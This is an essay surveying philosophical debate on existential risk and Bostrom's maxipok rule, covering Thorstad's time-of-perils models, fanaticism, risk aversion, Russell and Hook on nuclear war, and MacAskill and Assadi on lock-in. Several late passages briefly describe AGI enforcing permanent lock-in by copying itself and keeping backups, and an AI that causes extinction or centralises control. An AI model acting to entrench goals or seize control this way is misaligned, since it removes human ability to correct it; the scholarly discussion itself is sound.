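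The value of a large future population also depends on how we combine the wellbeing of different lives. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. Raising them all to 2 makes the average 2, while adding new people at 1.5 can never bring the average above 1.5, however many are added. On the average view, helping the existing people would therefore matter more if only these people counted. But Tarsney and Thomas point out that the average should include everyone else who ever lives, such as past people and animals. Suppose there have been 10^20 of these others, with an average wellbeing of zero. Adding 10^16 people at 1.5 then raises the overall average more than a million times as much as helping the ten billion does. With so many others included, the average view comes close to critical-level utilitarianism,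 with the others' average wellbeing as the critical level. A large future is therefore very valuable if future people live better than that average, and very bad if they live worse.

Some efforts to reduce extinction risk look effective. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that work on detecting dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s cost an expected fourteen cents per life saved. In many other cases it is hard to tell whether an action raises or lowers the risk. Bostrom says that if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved, but that this effect could be good or bad. Anyone who accepts his argument has to judge most ordinary good deeds by consequences that nobody can predict.

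The premise that other effects are small or fade is easiest to assess with a little algebra. Let p be the chance of a good future, V its value, and suppose that every other future is worth nothing. The expected value is pV, and an action that changes both p and V slightly changes it by about

V × (change in p) + p × (change in V)

Someone who follows maxipok counts only the left-hand term, which does no harm if nobody can change V. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi accept that focusing only on existential risk would be justified if all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. They think that condition is false, mainly because of lock-in. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, says that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed in the coming century, and that people can influence which ones do.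 If so, a measure that makes humanity safer may also make its future worse, and the right-hand term can outweigh the left.

### What kind of rule maxipok is

Bostrom himself calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, because there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He intends it to help people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind set priorities. It therefore isn't meant for a parent deciding how to spend the evening or a judge deciding a case. He argues that altruism is scarce and should go where it does the most good.

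A reader who commented on *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a rule of thumb can be helpful or unhelpful but cannot be false. MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger claim, that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. Bostrom could reject that claim and still keep maxipok as a rule of thumb, but he would then need a way to recognise when following it would be a mistake.

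Maxipok can lead to the opposite choice from maximin, the similar-sounding rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose a government can spend its money on vaccines that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%, or on an enormous party. Extinction remains possible either way, so the worst case for both choices is that everyone dies. That outcome is better if people have had the party first, so a government following maximin would choose the party. Under maxipok it would choose the vaccines, because they make extinction less likely.

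This problem with maximin would arise even if the vaccines worked perfectly, because nobody can eliminate every risk. Bostrom's example is a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical collapse in the state of space itself, which might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment.

### Different ways to maximise survival

Even someone who cares only about survival has to decide what to maximise. Suppose that under policy A, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving each century. Under policy B, the chance is 80% in the first century and 99% in every century after that.

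| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving one century | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of surviving two centuries | 81% | 79.2% |
| Chance of surviving three centuries | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Chance of surviving ten centuries | 34.9% | 73.1% |
| Chance of surviving a hundred centuries | 0.003% | 29.6% |
| Expected number of centuries survived | 9 | 80 |

The bottom row is the sum of the chances of surviving to the end of each century. For A this is 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ..., which equals 0.9/0.1 = 9. For B it is 0.8 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ...), which equals 0.8/0.01 = 80.

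Policy A is better if the goal is for humanity to survive this century or the next, and B is better if the goal is survival for three centuries or more. Scheffler's thought experiment might lead a person to want mainly that her grandchildren have a world to live in, which would give her good reason to choose A. Frick's preference for a long history favours B. If the goal were for humanity to survive for ever, the policies would tie, because any constant risk above zero makes the chance of that zero.

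Counting lives can change the ranking again. If A supported ten billion lives a century and B one billion, A would have more expected future lives (90 billion against 80 billion), even though its expected future would be much shorter.

Maxipok doesn't specify a single date either. For Bostrom, premature extinction means extinction before technological maturity, so avoiding it means surviving until then. If reaching maturity takes two centuries, A is slightly better, and if it takes three, B is.

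### What one safer century is worth

Policy B has a long expected future because its later centuries are so safe. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much the case for reducing existential risk depends on this. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord in which every century of human life is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and no other kind of catastrophe occurs. Constant risk may suit a static society better than a changing one, but it makes the reasoning easy to follow. The expected value of the future is

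v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + ... = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. We can calculate the gain in three steps.

1. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr.
2. If humanity does get through, it has this century, worth v, and the expected value of the rest, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r.
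3. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, which equals fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Halving a higher risk raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future it protects is proportionally shorter. Removing this century's risk entirely gains only one century's worth of value.

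If we compare cuts of the same absolute size, reducing the risk is worth less when the risk is high. Lowering it by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. If people spread through space in every direction, value might grow with the cube of time. The same reduction is then worth about 60 times the present century at a risk of 20%, and about 75 million times at 0.2%. Growth can therefore make the stakes astronomical, but much more easily for people who think the risk is low. If value did not grow, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth in every century, rather than just this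 one, would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

The simple model gives a much lower figure than Bostrom's 100 million lives. If a billion people live about a century each, v is 10^9 lives, so lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 gains 10^-8 × 10^9/r lives. That is 50 lives if the risk is 20% a century, 1,000 if it is 1%, and 10,000 if it is 0.1%. To get 100 million, Bostrom has to assume that once humanity is past the present danger, it will almost certainly last for the remaining ten million centuries.

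Thorstad makes a similar criticism by separating the risk of extinction in one period from the cumulative risk over a long time. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk per century must be only about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is about 100,000 times lower than the 20% risk that many people who worry about extinction believe we face now. Reducing the cumulative risk by 10^-8 may therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, most of which would be up to people not yet born. If this generation runs a one in ten risk and the aim is an average of one in a million, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it.

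Preventing one kind of catastrophe is also worth less if another is likely to happen anyway. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years. In their most favourable case, each year of life saved cost 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50, or to $250 if the spending reduces biological risk only in this century. By comparison, the best global health charities can save a year of life for roughly $100.

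### The time of perils

Many people who want to prioritise reducing extinction risk also think the risk is high. Thorstad argues that they can combine these views only if the danger will soon pass. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Under this hypothesis, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the next few centuries.

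Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and that the risk then falls to s. The future after the danger is worth v(1 − s)/s, which can be a very large number. A reduction of f in this century's risk makes humanity more likely to reach that future, and the gain from this is

fr × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the extra chance of getting through this century. The second is the chance of getting through the other perilous centuries, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. The perilous centuries themselves add a small gain, never more than fv. The table gives the total value, in centuries of human life, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the perilous period is 20%.

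| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(In the text of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same risk every day for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if she survives. The first should therefore do a great deal to get through Saturday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has.

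People who think that risk is high today usually point to the dangerous technologies that humans have invented. Humans will presumably invent more, which on its face is a reason to expect the risk to rise. Believers in a time of perils have to explain why it would fall instead.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad replies that these virtues probably wouldn't help enough. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so if either government came to care about everyone on Earth rather than only its own citizens, it would have less than seven times as many people to protect. And voters may reject governments that are much more patient than they are. These are reasonable doubts about each virtue separately, but the gains from several virtues can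 multiply. Thorstad concedes that a combination might be enough, though he has seen no detailed argument that it would be.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, consumption creates existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to move workers and research into safety. Under a range of conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero, which gives humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

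Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. The risks that most worry pessimists, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, come from technology, and safety research can also produce dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. In practice, each country would rather others paid, and future people cannot vote on the spending.

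Others expect settling space to make humanity safe, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. A few settlers on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile AI or people determined to spread a disease. Settlements in distant star systems might have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for millennia, and the table shows how little a reduction in risk is worth if the danger lasts that long.

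Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a significant gap because Ord attributes most of this century's existential risk to AI, so how AI turns out may affect the level of risk in later centuries more than anything else.

Defenders of maxipok do not need to be confident that safety is coming. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that two perilous centuries will be followed by a risk of one in a million per century. If that happens, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries of human life, so the 1% chance alone adds 160 centuries to the expected value. Thorstad would want to know where the 1% comes from. In Pierson and Gibert's interview, *David Thorstad*, he says the time of perils is among the speculative ideas that lack the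 kind of evidence he admires in work on global health. If nobody can give a good reason for choosing 1% rather than one in a billion, the calculation offers little guidance, because its result depends almost entirely on that number.

### Very small chances of very great value

Suppose a foundation can either save a million people for certain or fund a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. If 10^16 lives are at stake, the project has a hundred times the expected value. But there is only one chance in 100 million that it will prevent extinction. Otherwise, a million people whom the foundation could have saved die, and the project makes no difference to whether humanity survives. Even at longer odds, the project would still have the higher expected value if the possible future were large enough to compensate. Philosophers call this willingness to sacrifice almost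 anything for a tiny chance of something vast "fanaticism".

Many probabilities are tiny because they describe the effect of a single donor or project. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, but elections still matter. If the risk of extinction this century is anywhere near 19%, governments acting together could probably reduce it by much more than one in 100 million. Fanaticism is a more serious problem when even everyone's combined effort would have almost no chance of making a difference.

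It is also very hard to know that a probability is tiny. Bostrom warns that when scientists estimate a very small risk, the chance of a flaw in their analysis may be greater than the risk itself. Suppose they calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their reasoning is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is about one in a million.

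Bostrom uses this point to show that small risks deserve attention, but it also gives reason to doubt claims that a project will slightly reduce risk. No one can estimate a project's effect on the risk to within one in 100 million, and some well-meant projects make matters worse. If a project is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, its expected value is zero, however many lives are at stake.

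Another, more technical reason to doubt that we should always maximise expected value comes from decision theory. On the standard theory, we should maximise expected utility, where utility measures how strongly someone prefers an outcome. Mogensen explains that this need not be the same as maximising expected wellbeing. If a gamble can have infinitely many possible outcomes, natural extensions of the theory's axioms imply that utility has an upper limit. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 units of utility if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite, so she would prefer playing the game to any prize it could give her. A limit on utility prevents this. But total wellbeing has no limit, since there could always be more happy people, so utility cannot keep rising in proportion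 to it.

A limit on utility also prevents fanaticism. If no future, however large, could add more than a billion times the utility of saving a million people, then a chance of less than one in a billion could never outweigh saving them for certain. Many philosophers find it very hard to believe that utility must be limited. If the limit is high enough, the value of a long human future may also fall well below it, in which case the limit will make no practical difference to decisions about extinction.

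Mogensen argues that if utility is bounded, how we should judge human survival could, strangely, depend on whether there are aliens and how happy they are. He models utility as an S-shaped curve that is steepest around a world containing nothing of value. Someone who thinks the universe as a whole is very good is near the top of the curve, where losses matter more than gains, so she should be cautious about risks to value. Someone who thinks it is full of suffering is near the bottom, where gains matter more than losses, and should be willing to gamble.

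### Risk aversion

Cautious people should try hardest to prevent extinction if it is the worst thing that could happen, but a long future full of misery could be much worse. If humanity died out, the suffering of other animals would still end once the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. A spacefaring humanity could spread suffering much further.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew challenges longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most. He thinks that if humanity avoids extinction, its future may hold vast happiness or vast misery. He combines this with Lara Buchak's theory that people may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify.

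To apply Buchak's theory, we start with the value of the worst possible outcome. For each step up to a better one, we add the improvement multiplied by g(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If g(p) is p, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use p² instead, which makes an even chance of 0 or 100 worth 25 to her rather than 50.

Mogensen sets out Pettigrew's model with these figures. One unit of value is a year of life at a very high level of wellbeing.

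| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |
| Long and very happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
| Extinction this century | 1 in 100 | 10^4 |
| Mediocre, or good but short | Nearly 99% | 10^11 |

If humanity avoids extinction, the expected value of its future is about 100 trillion, far above the 10,000 for extinction. But with g(p) = p², the future is worth about minus 1.9 trillion, so extinction is better. Squaring reduces the weight of the happy future from one in 100,000 to about one in ten billion, while it roughly doubles the weight of the miserable one. Someone less cautious would also get this result if they raised p to any power above about 1.38.

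Mogensen objects that the model makes extinction look safer than it is. The model leaves out the animals who would remain and the possibility that something else with advanced technology, such as an AI that had caused the extinction, would take our place.

He also argues that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make a cautious person behave more like someone who maximises expected value. Suppose she can have 2 units of wellbeing for certain, or an even chance of 1 or 4. With g(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1.75, so she takes the certain 2 units. Now suppose she has the same two options, but thinks the world also contains 0, 5 or 10 units of wellbeing that she cannot affect, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The total is then uncertain even if she takes the safe option. It is worth 5.4 with the safe option and 5.57 with the gamble, so she should take the gamble.

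This effect can be very large for human survival. Consider a case where wellbeing elsewhere has a 20% chance of totalling 10^25, a 20% chance of totalling −10^25, and a 60% chance of totalling zero. In Pettigrew's model, survival is then better than extinction even for someone who raises p to the power of 21. Mogensen calls these assumptions very crude, and the result requires the rest of the universe to matter enormously more than the human future.

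Buchak thinks we have a duty to be cautious when we make decisions for future people. Because we do not know how much risk they would accept, she thinks we should assume they are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. Mogensen doubts that this assumption can guide choices about extinction, which determine whether those people exist. A person has no level of wellbeing in outcomes where she never exists, so we cannot calculate what a risky choice is worth to her. He also describes a lottery in which two cautious people both prefer one option, although the other gives them more total wellbeing whichever ticket is drawn. Respecting people's attitudes to risk can therefore conflict with bringing about the best outcome.

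Still, we may be unsure whether Buchak is right. Mogensen knows of nobody who thinks we should be especially willing to take risks with future people, so if we average over the views that people do hold, we end up somewhat cautious. This caution need not make extinction the better choice. On the figures in Pettigrew's model, someone who is unsure whether to use p (ordinary expected value) or p², and who weights each by her confidence in it, would have to be more than 98% confident in p² for extinction to be better, because the happy future is so valuable.

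## Safer futures that would be worse

Some measures that make extinction less likely also make life worse for the people who survive. Philosophers argued about one such choice during the Cold War, when some people in the West thought they should risk Soviet rule rather than nuclear war.

### Red or dead

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell took both sides at different times. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) dates the changes. In October 1945, Russell wrote that he would prefer "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to world rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. He wanted other nations to form a confederation and make the Soviet Union join it, by war if necessary. In January 1948, he argued that a war fought before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs "might be so short as not to involve utter ruin". In 1959, an interviewer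 asked him whether he would really have used the bombs if the Soviets had refused, and he said yes.

Perkins (1994) distinguishes this conditional proposal from an outright call for war. Lackey thinks the distinction makes little difference, since Russell's condition was that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty.

Russell reasoned as a utilitarian. He expected East and West to fight an immense atomic war eventually if both had the bomb, so a smaller war in which only one side had it seemed the lesser evil. But he had his facts wrong. According to Lackey, the United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. When its bombers practised a night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one completed its mission as planned. Lackey thinks a real attack would have massacred innocent Russians and then brought the Red Army into Western Europe, the outcome Russell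 most wanted to prevent.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1953 both sides had tested hydrogen weapons. In January 1958, Russell proposed an immediate end to nuclear tests by agreement (*Bertrand Russell on Negotiations*, 1958). The next month, according to Christianity Today, *Time* attributed to him the view that Communist domination was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. He may have cared about freedom as much as before and changed his view because he expected a war to be more destructive. In 1948 he had expected a war that civilisation would survive, and by 1958 he no longer did.

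That spring Russell argued with the American philosopher Sidney Hook in the magazine *The New Leader*. Three years later, in *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) criticised people who used Patrick Henry's slogan "Give me Liberty, or give me Death" to justify nuclear war. Henry's death might have helped to free his country, Russell argued, but a nuclear war could not produce ordered liberty. It might end the human species, leave a few bands of plunderers, or at best produce harsh governments that rationed everything. He wrote that "while men continue to exist, improvement is possible". Later generations could reform or overthrow a communist government, however bad it was, as people had done with earlier tyrannies.

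Hook (1962) replied in *Partisan Review* that the Cold War was about human freedom, including the freedom to say no to tyranny. He thought it absurd that the West could choose only between nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror might hold until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead" if it disarmed alone.

Hook also doubted that a communist tyranny would pass as earlier ones had. People had been able to resist Hitler partly because some countries were still free or hostile to him, and after a general surrender no such countries would remain. Hook added that communist governments organise their own underground movements to destroy the real ones. A government with the world's only nuclear weapons could also threaten to wipe out any community that sheltered rebels. People who had disarmed for fear of nuclear destruction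 would then have the same reason to hand the rebels over.

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued in a 1958 book, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, that the atomic bomb could destroy life and totalitarian rule could destroy the kind of life worth living. He did not recommend war, but he thought people could rightly risk even humanity's existence for the sake of a free life.

We can compare these views with a simple calculation. Suppose a free future is worth 1, extinction 0, and a future that begins with submission t. If resistance carries a chance e of extinction and otherwise preserves freedom, its expected value is 1 − e, so it is better than submission whenever e is less than 1 − t.

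Russell expected tyranny to end. If it lasted two centuries that were worth nothing, and a million years of freedom followed, then t, the value of a future with tyranny as a fraction of the value of a free one, would be 0.9998. Resistance would be justified only if it carried less than a 0.02% risk of extinction. If tyranny lasted forever and halved the value of the future, resistance would be justified at any extinction risk below 50%. If life without freedom is not worth securing, as Jaspers suggested, t is zero or less, and any chance of staying free is worth taking.

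The calculation supports Russell's position only if it includes the generations who would live after the tyranny. For people already alive, a tyranny of two centuries would last the rest of their lives. The calculation also leaves out a war that kills many people but not everyone, and assumes that submission would be safe, which Hook denied.

Announcing that survival comes first may also invite threats. In 1959 Russell argued that nuclear policy was foolish by comparing it with Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves is disgraced. But Lackey points out that if one driver knows the other will swerve, he does best to drive straight on. A government that would give up anything to avoid war therefore gives its opponents a reason to demand more. Lackey also thinks Russell failed to foresee how much more stable deterrence would become by the late 1960s,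 once each side could retaliate after a first strike. This supports Hook's claim that there were other choices besides war and surrender, though we cannot infer how large the risk was from the fact that no war came.

Russell also had an argument that does not depend on how long tyranny lasts. A nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel. Even if a country may risk its own destruction to keep its form of government, he could not see how it had the right to risk the lives of people in uninvolved countries.

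### The cost of a strong world government

Russell and Hook's disagreement was largely about whether tyranny could become permanent. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi assume that a loss of freedom could last for ever. In their bioterrorism example, Strong World Government, forming a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes civilisation permanently 5% less valuable.

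To judge any action, they compare it with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money at their disposal. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. With x for the action and b for the baseline, and catastrophe worth nothing, the action improves expected value by

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

MacAskill and Assadi call the left-hand term the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The right-hand term is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

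| | Without the world government | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of avoiding catastrophe (P) | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value of the future if people avoid it (K) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value (P × K) | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05, so it lowers expected value by 0.04. It would break even if it removed a 5% risk of extinction, and it would be worth having if it removed a larger one. Other dangers do not change this break-even point if the government does not affect them.

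The result depends on the 1% risk ending with this century. Suppose bioterrorists posed the same risk in every later century, and only the world government could remove it. If we add up expected value century by century, the free world is ahead after nine centuries, but the world government overtakes it in the tenth.

The 5% loss outweighs the gain in safety only if it is also permanent, or nearly so. MacAskill and Assadi recommend, among other measures, that major international treaties lapse unless governments renew them. If such a lapse actually dissolved the world government after the first of a thousand equally valuable centuries, the loss would be only 0.005% of the future's value, and removing a 1% risk would easily justify it.

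### Futures that are either excellent or almost worthless

MacAskill and Assadi think the best defence of maxipok is a premise they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, humanity's possible futures fall into two clusters, one very valuable and one close to worthless, with little in between, whatever people do. People could then change the chance of ending up in the good cluster, but they could not make a good future permanently 5% worse. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

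MacAskill and Assadi test maxipok by restating it as a claim about the decisions that matter most for the far future. The claim is that an action that achieves, say, 90% of the greatest possible gain overall must also achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible gain from reducing existential risk. The Strong World Government case would be a counterexample, because refusing the government is the better choice but does nothing to reduce existential risk. But if Dichotomy is true, important decisions are never like this.

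Dichotomy could be true if good societies keep improving. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. If so, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the value open to it might go on to achieve 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind. Even without a dictator, people might never discover what is best, or might put their own interests first.

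A more technical argument for convergence is based on how people's spending changes as they grow richer. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral aims. Each extra unit of x adds less satisfaction than the last, while each extra unit of y adds about the same. Even if she cares only a little about moral aims, she will eventually spend nearly all her additional wealth on them.

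But some selfish desires also have no natural limit. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect as many stars as possible. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and their rivalry could use up any amount of wealth. People who spend on moral aims may also be mistaken about morality, and build endless temples to a favoured god. One reader of the paper replied that people who sincerely wanted to do whatever was right would tend to agree once they had shared their information. That might make their futures alike, but those futures would not be good if everyone shared the same mistake.

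Dichotomy could also be true if value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. MacAskill and Assadi illustrate this with "Common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, and the Earth is a natural paradise. It seems wrong to give this up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

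In an online debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill used a similar society that never leaves the solar system and lasts about five billion years. Humanity could in principle reach some 10^22 stars. If value is proportional to size, one such society for certain is worse than a gamble with a chance of just over one in 10^22 of filling all those stars with such societies, and extinction otherwise. MacAskill finds this wild. He would also hesitate to accept a 90% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of a society twenty times as large, even though the gamble doubles the expected size. But he thinks views on which extra people add less and less value have serious problems too.

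To support Dichotomy, the upper limit must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but not so low that the world has almost reached it already. Suffering creates a further difficulty. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. Suppose someone can use a technology that has a probability p of ending civilisation painlessly before this begins, but will otherwise make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, she should use it only if p is above 90%. (They write that p should be below 10%, apparently mixing up the two probabilities.)

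If badness keeps growing with size in this way but goodness does not, the worst possible future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would then make human survival bad in expectation, so the upper limit on value would support hastening extinction instead of maxipok. One reader thought it very unlikely that there would be enormous numbers of miserable lives, because people whose lives were that bad could choose to die, but beings whose captors kept them alive would not have that choice.

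Lastly, Dichotomy could be true if the best way of using resources were vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call what this use produces "valorium". If only pleasure matters, for example, valorium is whatever yields the most pleasure per unit of energy. They ask whether other good uses that people are likely to choose would produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value. If so, a civilisation that did not aim at valorium would produce little value by comparison, even if life in it were pleasant.

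Evidence is mixed on whether the best experiences are many times better than other good ones. Russell wrote in his autobiography that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and ten neutral years that include three days of the best experience possible. People who prefer the ten good years seem to doubt that the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than any they have had, though they may just be unable to imagine it. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

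They reject one argument for valorium's superiority, that almost every possible arrangement of matter has no value. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car either, but General Motors makes cars because it sets out to.

Even if valorium is far better than anything else, different groups might control different parts of space. If those who aim at valorium control 30% of the resources, the future will achieve about 30% of its possible value. Their share could equally be 10% or 80%, and people today might be able to shift it slightly. One reader objected that with a vast number of groups, the differences would average out, so the total would be much the same in most futures and hard to influence. Humanity's survival until it had spread through space would then matter most. This objection holds if the groups vary independently, but not if an early decision pushes most of them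 in the same direction.

Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who is unsure whether futures are all-or-nothing or spread evenly from worthless to excellent should assign a good deal of probability to futures in the middle. The exception is if the best futures would be enormously better on the all-or-nothing view, since that view could then dominate her calculations. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning would give even more weight to theories on which the best futures are better still, and so on without limit.

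### How smaller changes could last

Another argument for maxipok is that the effects of anything short of a catastrophe fade with time. Wars, dictatorships and changes in values would affect the people who lived through them but not the far future. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if only extinction has lasting effects, people should try to preserve civilisation in some form, which is a narrower aim than maxipok.

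They also think smaller changes can last. They consider lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction, most plausibly through space settlement or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least broadly human-level abilities. People have never been able to make a constitution permanent, because the officials who enforce it die and their successors may disagree. An AGI could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and consult earlier versions to check that its goals had not changed. A regime with such enforcers might achieve the permanence that Hook feared.

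Settling space could also make a division of power permanent, because whoever reached a star system first might be able to keep it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why they might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The distances are immense, targets are hard to hit across light-years, and the defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

Power that is temporary at first can also lead to lock-in. A dictator might use ten years in office to secure another twenty, and acquire AGI within that time.

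In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen worried that the effects of improving values and institutions would fade unless these were locked in soon, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much. These informal judgements depend on what counts as lock-in or extinction. MacAskill put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life passes a point of no return towards extinction this century at perhaps 1% to 5%.

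Even an AGI with fixed goals might not keep a society fixed. One reader of the paper pointed out that the AGI would keep learning about the world, and that what it learned could change how it understood the concepts in its goals. For example, a regime told to protect "freedom" for a million years might come to mean something different by the word.

MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to consider any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. They suggest preventing any single country or company from controlling AGI, and delaying irreversible choices, for example through a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

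### What maxipok may already cover

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that lock-in could happen but still defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. The reader argued that most harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, which would make them existential catastrophes that anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent. The reader allowed for exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that does not.

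If this is right, the Strong World Government case is possible but unusual, and maxipok remains a good rule of thumb. The reader did not show that most harmful lock-ins are so severe, but MacAskill and Assadi do not show how common moderate ones are, and their immortal dictator could produce a society of almost any value.

The same reader complained that the paper shows at most that some actions are better than those maxipok recommends. People also need a way to find those actions, and they might do worse by looking for them than by following the simpler rule. A reader of Forethought's summary raised a similar problem for maxipok itself, since people cannot agree whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead would make humanity safer. Trying to improve the future as well as protect it does not remove that uncertainty, and adds disagreement about what counts as an improvement.

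Another reader thought maxipok would be easier for rival governments to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should govern it. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Tyler John offered the deliberately cynical view that attempts to steer the far future are "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values. This objection applies less to measures that only delay lock-in, because they leave more of the choice to later generations.

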